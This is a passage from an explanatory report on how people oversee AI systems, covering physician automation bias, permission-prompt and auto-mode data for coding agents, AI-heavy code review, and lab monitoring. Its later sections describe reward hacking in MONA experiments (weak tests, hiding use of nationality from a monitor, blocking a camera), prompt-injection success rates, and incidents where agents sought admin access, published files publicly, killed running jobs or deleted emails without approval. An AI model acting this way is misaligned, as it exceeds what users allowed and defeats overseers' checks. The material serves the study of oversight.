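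There is also evidence that physicians don't copy chatbot output wholesale in ordinary care. In the randomised trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This result doesn't show how often these physicians would catch a wrong assessment.

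### What helps people notice errors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce automation bias. Their randomised trial had 72 AI-trained physicians and again used six cases, with errors in three of the recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of its advice, based on the average of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

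A traffic light shows a physician which cases need her attention, so checking takes less effort and she does not have to be more careful with every case. It also leaves part of the checking to other machines. If all three models make the same mistake, the light will be green, and physicians may then be more likely to accept the mistake than they would be without the light.

Explanations have a mixed record, and their format may matter. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, a familiar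 format for radiologists. Perhaps they can check a chain of reasoning against the image, while a list mainly gives them more options that sound plausible.

Another approach is a *cognitive forcing function*, which makes people think before they can proceed, for example by having them answer a question. In earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but they often found the most effective versions frustrating. However, *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

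A hospital could also require physicians to reach their own view before they see the machine's. *AI Consilium* reports that Everett and colleagues tested both orders in a 2026 randomised trial. Physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. Physicians with the AI didn't necessarily do better than the AI alone.

Hospitals can't find out which safeguards work just by asking the people who use them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports on 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Students in both groups gave the AI higher influence ratings than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that the AI changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better.

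### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments on its own coding agent, Claude Code. In August 2026, the company announced that Claude Code would by default stop asking many users to approve each action. In the new default, called *auto mode*, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company compared this classifier with human approvers.

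A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

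The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

By these counts, the testers would have added little as a second check. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed, so a company can't assume that a human and a classifier will make up for each other's mistakes.

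Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Habit or fatigue would explain the decline, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. An agent that doesn't stop to ask can work for longer, and the company was defending a change it had already decided to make. Anthropic reported the share of dangerous commands that each side caught in the experiment, but not how many safe ones each side refused. The second figure matters because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands, which would make it useless.

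The setting also differed from ordinary work. None of the testers risked losing their own code, and people who know they are in a test environment may reasonably worry less about a destructive command. On their own projects, they might read the prompts more carefully, or less carefully after months without an accident. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too low or too high for real users, but given the gap between 13.6% and 89%, these differences would have to be very large to reverse the result.

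People did better, and automated review did worse, in a study with a different kind of error. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of those seven, and an automated reviewer let through about 46%.

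A third group set rules for the agent in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group did worst, letting through about 60% of the excess actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts, which they usually approved. Members had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead.

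The two studies aren't directly comparable, but one difference may help explain why the classifier was so far ahead in Anthropic's. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous whatever the user wanted, but to recognise that an agent has gone too far, a reviewer must know what the user asked for and what that request implied. People have an advantage in judging this, and broad plans mostly raise the question of whether the agent has gone too far.

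People may also not notice when their attention slips. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, began with 12 participants. They could describe having checked less, but might not have noticed it as it happened. An approver who honestly reports that she reads everything could therefore be wrong.

### Reviewing a whole plan

A tester in Anthropic's experiment could judge the dangerous command by reading it, but a plan can be harmful because of how its steps combine or because a step is missing. People may also treat plans differently from commands. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests, though these rates don't measure whether users reject the right ones.

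*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closest to testing that. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent, built on the older model GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. Depending on the group, people could edit the plan, supervise each action, do both or do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

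The table shows the results for the flawed plans in the two groups that couldn't edit them.

| Task | People who distrusted the plan | Attempts that ended correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 11–20% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card and check the next bill | 11–21% | 72–78% |
| Book a television repair | 3–10% | 42–44% |

He and colleagues counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, which seems harsh for the credit card plan because it usually worked. The currency plan is a clearer failure. It put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so the agent left one exchange out. Armstrong had worried about summaries that conceal what a plan would do. Here people could read the entire plan, and at least 80% still trusted it. To see the problem, they also had to understand how the agent worked, which the researchers had explained in a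 tutorial.

Letting people edit the plans improved some and made others worse. The currency plan improved slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, but all three sound plans got worse. The plan for setting an alarm, for example, fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. A reviewer who changes plans can cause the same kind of loss as one who refuses good orders.

In one task, the agent's plan for a trip to Japan met the user's request, but while carrying it out, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match. It succeeded in 3–6% of attempts when nobody supervised its actions and in 22–23% when somebody did. No review of the plan would have caught this error, because the agent made it afterwards.

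Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied how to make people examine plans more critically. They had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

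The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Combining both kinds of question may not have helped, and may even have been harmful. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an organisation that polled its staff to choose a review procedure might well end up with the less effective one.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, people judged more accurately whether a plan was correct when the language model explained it. Letting the model refine its plan seemed to increase their trust without improving their accuracy. So a user who sends a plan back with comments may take the revision as proof that her comments fixed the problem.

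All of these plans were for short tasks, and none of the three studies compared narrow plans with broad ones. The plans' flaws were also within the task, such as a missing exchange. A year's purchasing plan for the hospital storeroom could contain 52 weekly orders that are each sensible but together leave the hospital dependent on one supplier. Nobody would find that flaw by reading the orders one at a time, and we don't know how many people would find it by reading the whole plan.

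To test how well people catch faults in plans a machine recommends, researchers could recruit experienced purchasing officers and randomly assign them plans that cover either a week or a year. They would plant faults of similar cost in both, some visible in a single order and others only when the orders are read together. Some officers would decide whether to approve the plan as a whole, others each order, and others both. The researchers would also have to count good plans that officers refused and include some faults that appear only when the system carries out the plan.

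The faults would need to be rare, as they are in a system that people have come to trust. If 2% of plans are faulty and each officer reviews 100, she will see about two faulty ones. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 90 faulty plans per group to distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 30%. Two plan lengths and three forms of approval make six groups, so the study would need at least 270 officers, and probably more because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. At 20 minutes a plan, each officer would spend over 33 hours reviewing. The number of officers and hours required may be one reason researchers so often plant errors in half of the cases instead.

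## Usage records of how much latitude AI agents are given

Companies that sell AI agents hold records of far more approvals than any experiment could collect. These records show how much latitude people give an agent in ordinary work, when their own files and deadlines are at stake. They seldom show whether that latitude was justified, because nobody has marked which approved actions were mistakes.

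Most published records concern coding assistants. Two of these assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, let users choose how much the agent may do before a person has to make a decision.

### Six settings

The table runs from the least latitude to the most.

| Setting | What a person still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Whether to use each piece of code | Early tools that complete code in an editor |
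| Plan for approval | Whether the plan goes ahead | Claude Code's Plan Mode |
| Prompt for each action | Whether each command runs | Claude Code's default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to change it |
| Standing permission | Whether a command runs, if no rule already allows it | Claude Code's allow-rules and "don't ask again" button |
| Automated check | What to do when the check keeps blocking the agent | Claude Code's auto mode; Codex's Auto-review |
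| No check | Nothing, unless the person interrupts | Claude Code's bypass mode; Codex's Full Access |

A standing permission can allow more than it appears to. A user tired of approving Python scripts, for example, can write a rule allowing every command that runs Python. But a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere, so Anthropic considers this rule practically equivalent to allowing any command.

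The same model can be easier or harder to attack depending on the setting. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The tests used the versions of both products that were public on 17 July 2026. Anthropic reports that the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in about 19% of attempts under Full Access and about 6% under Auto-review. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution.

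### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking first, in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

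Some of this rise probably reflects trust growing with experience, but heavy users may also have wanted more latitude from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared 152 days later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time had averaged almost five a day. Anthropic also notes that the default required approval for each action, so part of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences.

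Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic measured interruptions per *turn*, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Interruptions did not fall, as would be expected if experienced users had stopped paying attention. Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this favourable reading, approving each step is the weaker form of review.

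Some of the extra interruptions may simply replace refusals. A user who sees a prompt for each action can stop a bad command by refusing it, but once she turns the prompts off, she can only stop it by interrupting. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. And since both figures are averages over many users, they don't show whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt.

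In a sample of 500,000 user interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. Preventing damage wasn't among the common reasons, though some corrections may have prevented it. The interruptions are therefore good evidence that people watch the quality of the work, but weaker evidence that they would catch a dangerous action. Even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. That may be reasonable, since the typical turn lasts about 45 seconds.

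Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A user who relies on these stops is also letting the agent decide when to involve her.

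The study's second source was a sample of 998,481 *tool calls*, the individual actions that agents took through the API. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks but 67% of those for complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that sorted the calls sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People tend to be least involved in the details of the work that is hardest to judge, because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

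Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to take irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic could not link the calls into longer sequences, so the figure is weak evidence of how broad the agents' plans were.

### Deployment overhang

Most turns in Claude Code are short, and the median length hardly changed during the study, but the longest turns grew. Anthropic found that the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays to more narrowly defined work.

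The rise showed no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic argues that each release should have produced a jump if better models had been the only cause. It concludes that users were gradually giving more latitude to models that could already handle it. Anthropic uses the term *deployment overhang* for the gap between the autonomy models are capable of and the autonomy they exercise in practice.

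Anthropic supports this with records of its own staff's use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing this estimate directly with the 45 minutes, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, and its tests have no real-world consequences.

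METR's estimate also assumes a success rate of 50%. How much autonomy a model can "handle" depends on how many failures its user can tolerate, and someone who gives an agent only the tasks it will almost always finish may be choosing sensibly. A smooth curve also doesn't rule out better models as a cause, because people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would spread the effect of each release over time.

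If the overhang is real, it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will adopt AI more slowly than it improves, because these users held back. It also means that latitude could grow quickly without any new model if people changed their settings, and a regulator who examined only new releases would miss that growth.

### What users approve and what they bypass

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company thinks this high rate suggests that many people approve them without reading, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe.

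The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether users approve commands carelessly. If 2 in every 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of all commands, which is more than the users did. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of careless approval because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

The 97% also excludes every command that never produced a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule for shell commands (text instructions that control a computer). That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules such as the one for Python. If both are shares of all active command-line users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

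According to the same figures, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which has no permission prompts.

For example, if an agent tries to run 100 commands and a rule automatically allows 80 of them, the user sees 20 prompts. A user who refuses 3% of those prompts is refusing only about one in every 170 commands. A manager who looked only at the approval rate would not know that the user never saw most of the commands.

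### Why plans meet more resistance

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people are still in the habit of refusing but may reserve it for decisions that seem worth their time. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and they concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does.

Other records fit this explanation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read the transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions in each session, and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and when the work was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out.

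More expert users also got more work from each instruction. A novice's prompt led to about five actions, and an expert's to about 12. Expertise here meant knowledge of the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert when asking for an accounting script. Users who were better able to judge the results thus tended to give agents more latitude, the opposite of what we would expect if people delegated mainly because they lacked the knowledge to do the task themselves.

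The 70% may still overstate how much people control. When Claude offers three approaches and the user picks one, a classifier could reasonably credit the user with the decision, even though Claude chose the options. Counting decisions also gives naming a report the same weight as choosing a database.

A user who rejects a plan may still want the task done. They may like most of the plan, reject it to have one step changed, and then approve the next version. If each version had a 39% chance of rejection, users would approve 61% of plans at the first attempt, 24% at the second and 15% later. Every task would eventually go ahead, after an average of 1.6 versions. Users who reject plans for this reason still control what the agent does. But the rejection rate is weak evidence of how often people decide that a task shouldn't happen at all, and Anthropic doesn't report what follows a rejection.

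People who ask for a plan may be the ones who intend to read it. If everyone were shown a plan, the rejection rate could be much lower, because people who didn't want one would learn to click past it.

### The change of default

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode. In this mode, a classifier replaces the permission prompts, but Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users who had set a different default kept it, and Enterprise plan customers could still opt in or wait. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on the same three plans in most Claude apps the following week.

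The new default, auto mode, gave the agent more latitude with users who had read every prompt, but less with those who had worked in bypass mode and accepted the change, because a classifier now checked commands. Auto mode also sets aside the broadest standing rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier. Anthropic says that the company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks altogether. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May had included a blocked action.

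A default can also change the behaviour of people who never make a choice. The earlier rise in auto-approval happened user by user over hundreds of sessions, but the new default could affect many users in one day. The change was easy to notice because Anthropic announced it and explained how to reverse it.

To support the change, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because users chose their own settings, the gap could reflect either a better check in auto mode or riskier work in the manual group. People who know they are working on a live database, for example, may prefer to approve each command. A model graded the harm, and the sessions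 came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

The October extension covers other apps, but all the published data came from Claude Code. Anthropic observed in February that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare it before release, and that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. A check that works well for code may therefore work less well in those apps. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but the published results don't measure this.

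Even in software, the new default moves much of the human review later. At Adobe and the robotics company Nuro, agents work in auto mode and engineers receive the finished changes. Anthropic reports that auto mode users in its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more changes, which is useful only if somebody has time to review them.

### When work arrives faster than people can review it

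Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. (This is a different team from the one that studied people's trust in flawed plans.) In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

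The company nearly reached the target in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, up from almost none at the start. The researchers estimated AI's effect by comparing how each developer's output changed after adopting the tools with how output changed among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with continued use.

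Review changed just as much. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the added ones were larger, so a reviewer who spent the same total time as before would have had less than half as long for each line of code. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. A larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

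The company set a target for output, which put pressure on reviewers, but it did not explicitly decide to remove people from review. Because this official measure of success counted only completed work, it recorded the extra code but not the change in who checked it.

There is little evidence of harm, since the company didn't have to reverse or fix a larger share of changes after they went live. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught, or people had previously reviewed more than they needed to. A sensible approver checks less when the work improves, as in the Aghion-Tirole model. But these measures only count faults that somebody has found. Code review also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, as He and colleagues note, and a count of later repairs would not reveal a loss of that knowledge until someone needed it.

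The data came from one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending for AI tools. The company took no part in the analysis. The researchers are confident that AI raised output, but they are not confident of the exact amount because they could not randomly assign developers to use AI.

Public code shows a milder version of the change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests in the public AI projects of 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI involvement, a rate that stayed steady from early 2024. The rate for those with AI involvement was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, which suggests a few very productive people account for most of it. The rate fell from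 about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", a term that suggests people running many agents at once.

The average amount of review can therefore look adequate even when review drops sharply among the people who delegate the most. Yet reviewers who do engage with AI-generated code seem to put in extra work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. Many AI-written pull requests get no review at all, according to other research it cites.

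Developers increasingly use AI to review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the code were valid. This careful checking only covers problems that the AI has raised. A quarter of the developers used AI to decide which changes to review, so they may never look at a fault that the AI misses, as with the traffic-light ratings for physicians.

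### Records from inside AI companies

AI companies face the same problem with their own products. Anthropic says human code review has become the bottleneck in its work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company describes this with Amdahl's law, which is also the basis for Gwern's argument that people slow agents down.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype *R&D Automation Index*, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research. (O\*NET is a database of what people do in about 1,000 American jobs.) The levels are:

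- **0:** AI adds nothing.
- **1:** AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up, but doesn't change how the work is done.
- **2:** AI *assists* by speeding up parts of the task. A person mostly drives the work and reviews everything.
- **3:** AI *collaborates* by doing large parts under close direction. A person still makes the decisions and joins the parts together.
- **4:** AI *leads* by completing most of the task from a general request. A person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
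- **5:** AI works alone from start to finish, with little or no human involvement.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most here because at level 4 the person no longer makes the decisions along the way and mainly approves what the system has done.

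The index can't show how well people do this. Anthropic based it on its own models' ratings of internal records such as messages and documents. As with the storeroom's orders, careful and careless approvals could leave much the same record, and both would count as level 4. If approval became a formality throughout a department, the department's work would arguably belong at level 5, but the index might not change. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on this scale "quite subjective".

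Anthropic's monitoring figures are another indication of how little of this work people can read. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before it happens. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of the company's own research, emphasizes human help more. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The agents were not yet reliable enough to work alone on tasks of this length. The figure doesn't separate brief clarifications from rescues, and it excludes failed tasks.

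By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. The researchers could no longer closely supervise every step, because even if they had done nothing but watch, they would have had only about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

OpenAI adds that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This suggests that researchers mostly delegate execution, much as Claude Code's users do. But the amount of planning text doesn't reliably show how much influence the planning has. A half-page plan can determine the purpose of thousands of lines of code, so agents could take over much of the planning without increasing this fraction much.

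Outsiders have checked some of these claims. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the speed-up comes from using AI as a research assistant. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had redacted a lot from the published version, partly to avoid showing others how to go faster, and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

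### What the companies don't publish

Most figures on how much latitude AI agents are given come from the companies that grant and sell that latitude, often using their own models to make the assessments. The companies have a commercial interest in the results, which doesn't make the figures wrong, and several are unflattering. But outsiders can't repeat the measurements without the same records.

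OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often Codex users approve, reject or bypass requests, so it is unclear whether Claude Code's users are typical. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how long people look at a request before approving it. Anthropic's study of planning decisions leaves out non-interactive use, in which an agent runs without a person taking part. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and it is probably where people give agents some of the greatest latitude.

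The figures also don't separate narrow plans from broad ones. With a 39% rejection rate, users might be scrutinizing small fixes and readily accepting large redesigns, or the reverse. A company could show which by sorting plans by how long they would run, what they could change and how much they could spend, and reporting the rejection rate for each group. It would also have to report how many rejected plans were revised and resubmitted, and how many tasks users abandoned.

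To learn more about permission prompts without planting dangerous commands, a company could run its automated check silently while users approve actions by hand, and record how often they allow a command the check would have blocked. People would then have to review a random sample of these disagreements, because some of the commands would be harmless. They would also need to review some commands that both the user and the check allowed, to find mistakes that both missed.

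## Tests and incidents in which AI systems exceeded a limited task

The users in Anthropic's records chose how much their coding agents could do, even if some chose carelessly, but an AI system can also go beyond what anyone allowed. Its training may have taught it a longer plan than the task called for, or it may get around an obstacle in a way nobody had considered. Researchers have produced such behaviour in tests, and AI companies and a government laboratory disclosed several real cases in 2026.

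### How training can lengthen a plan

Developers often train AI systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system acts, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. When a task has several steps, ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and the rewards that follow. A system can therefore learn to take a step that earns no reward itself but increases a later one. Systems learn useful planning this way, but they can also learn *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designer would not want. A hack that takes several steps can be hard to catch because each step may look harmless.

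Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to remove the incentive for these longer hacks. The name stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, and the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Their method changes training as follows:

1. The system takes one step of the task.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, estimates how useful that step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to.
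3. Training makes the step more or less likely according to its own reward and the overseer's estimate. Rewards from later steps don't count.

If *r₁*, *r₂* and so on are the rewards for each step, and *γ* again sets how much later steps count, the two methods teach a system to maximise different things at step 1:

*Ordinary training: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …*

*MONA: r₁ + the overseer's estimate*

A system trained with MONA can still carry out a long plan, but the foresight has to come from the overseer. Training gives the system no reason to take a step that sets up a later reward unless the overseer would recognise that step as useful. This holds even for reward hacks that the overseer has never thought of and couldn't detect.

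In one experiment, a small Google language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another AI model scored the test cases for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the language model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on a thorough set of tests the researchers had held back. When trained with MONA, it got a lower measured score but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, so we can infer little about real coding tools from the size of the gain.

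In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training and MONA both produced rewrites that satisfied the monitor, but the ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, that model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

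One applicant in the loan experiment earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when she was presented as Welsh, but stressed how little money she had left when she was presented as English. Armstrong had worried that people would have to judge a plan from a summary, and an approver who read only one of these summaries would have had little reason to object.

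In the third experiment, a program pushed boxes into a hole on a simple grid. It earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 for each step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. A program that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. The point for the second box offsets the penalty for a detour of up to 100 steps. With MONA, blocking the camera lost the program 0.01 points and earned no approval, so it didn't learn to do it. Longer planning horizons tended to improve the program's performance but also made it more likely to block the camera, which is the danger in extending an AI's tasks a little at a time.

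MONA reduces performance almost by definition, because the system no longer pursues the highest total reward. It excludes harmful strategies that the overseer can't understand, but also excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues mention AlphaGo, which played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated that move poorly. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, since developers can usually still detect and correct reward hacking.

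The benefit also disappears if the overseer's estimate depends on results. When the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the loan decision and used the outcome as the estimate, the hidden use of nationality came back. MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into one step, such as code that lists the expected answers, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge. For a hospital's stock assistant, that might mean approving a week's orders instead of a year's strategy. The method therefore works best where people could already have limited the plan.

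### Narrow requests and wide actions

These experiments used artificial tasks, most of them only two steps long. Similar behaviour has occurred in ordinary work, though the published cases don't show whether this kind of training caused it. Anthropic describes three actions by Claude that the auto mode classifier blocked inside the company. In one, somebody asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In another, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the third, during a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

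The billing case shows that completing a task is poor evidence that an agent stayed within the task's limits. Full control includes the ability to read bills, so the agent would have passed a test that checked only whether the user could read them. Anthropic chose these examples to promote its classifier, and the classifier's three successes don't show how often it misses such actions.

An agent that is only supposed to make suggestions can also start carrying them out. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February incident involving Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her instruction before acting. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent seems to have lost the instruction to wait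 when it condensed the inbox's contents to fit its working memory. It began deleting emails, and Yue had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

The agent could already delete emails, and only a sentence in its instructions limited it to making recommendations. Nobody had given it more freedom to act that day. If Yue had given it permission to read emails but not delete them, it could not have deleted any, even after losing that instruction.

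### How often agents overstep in tests

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 reported cases of overstepping into 286 short tasks. For each task, they listed one or more actions that the user had not authorised, but left the agent able to take them. Four models, in various settings, made 6,864 attempts and took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of them.

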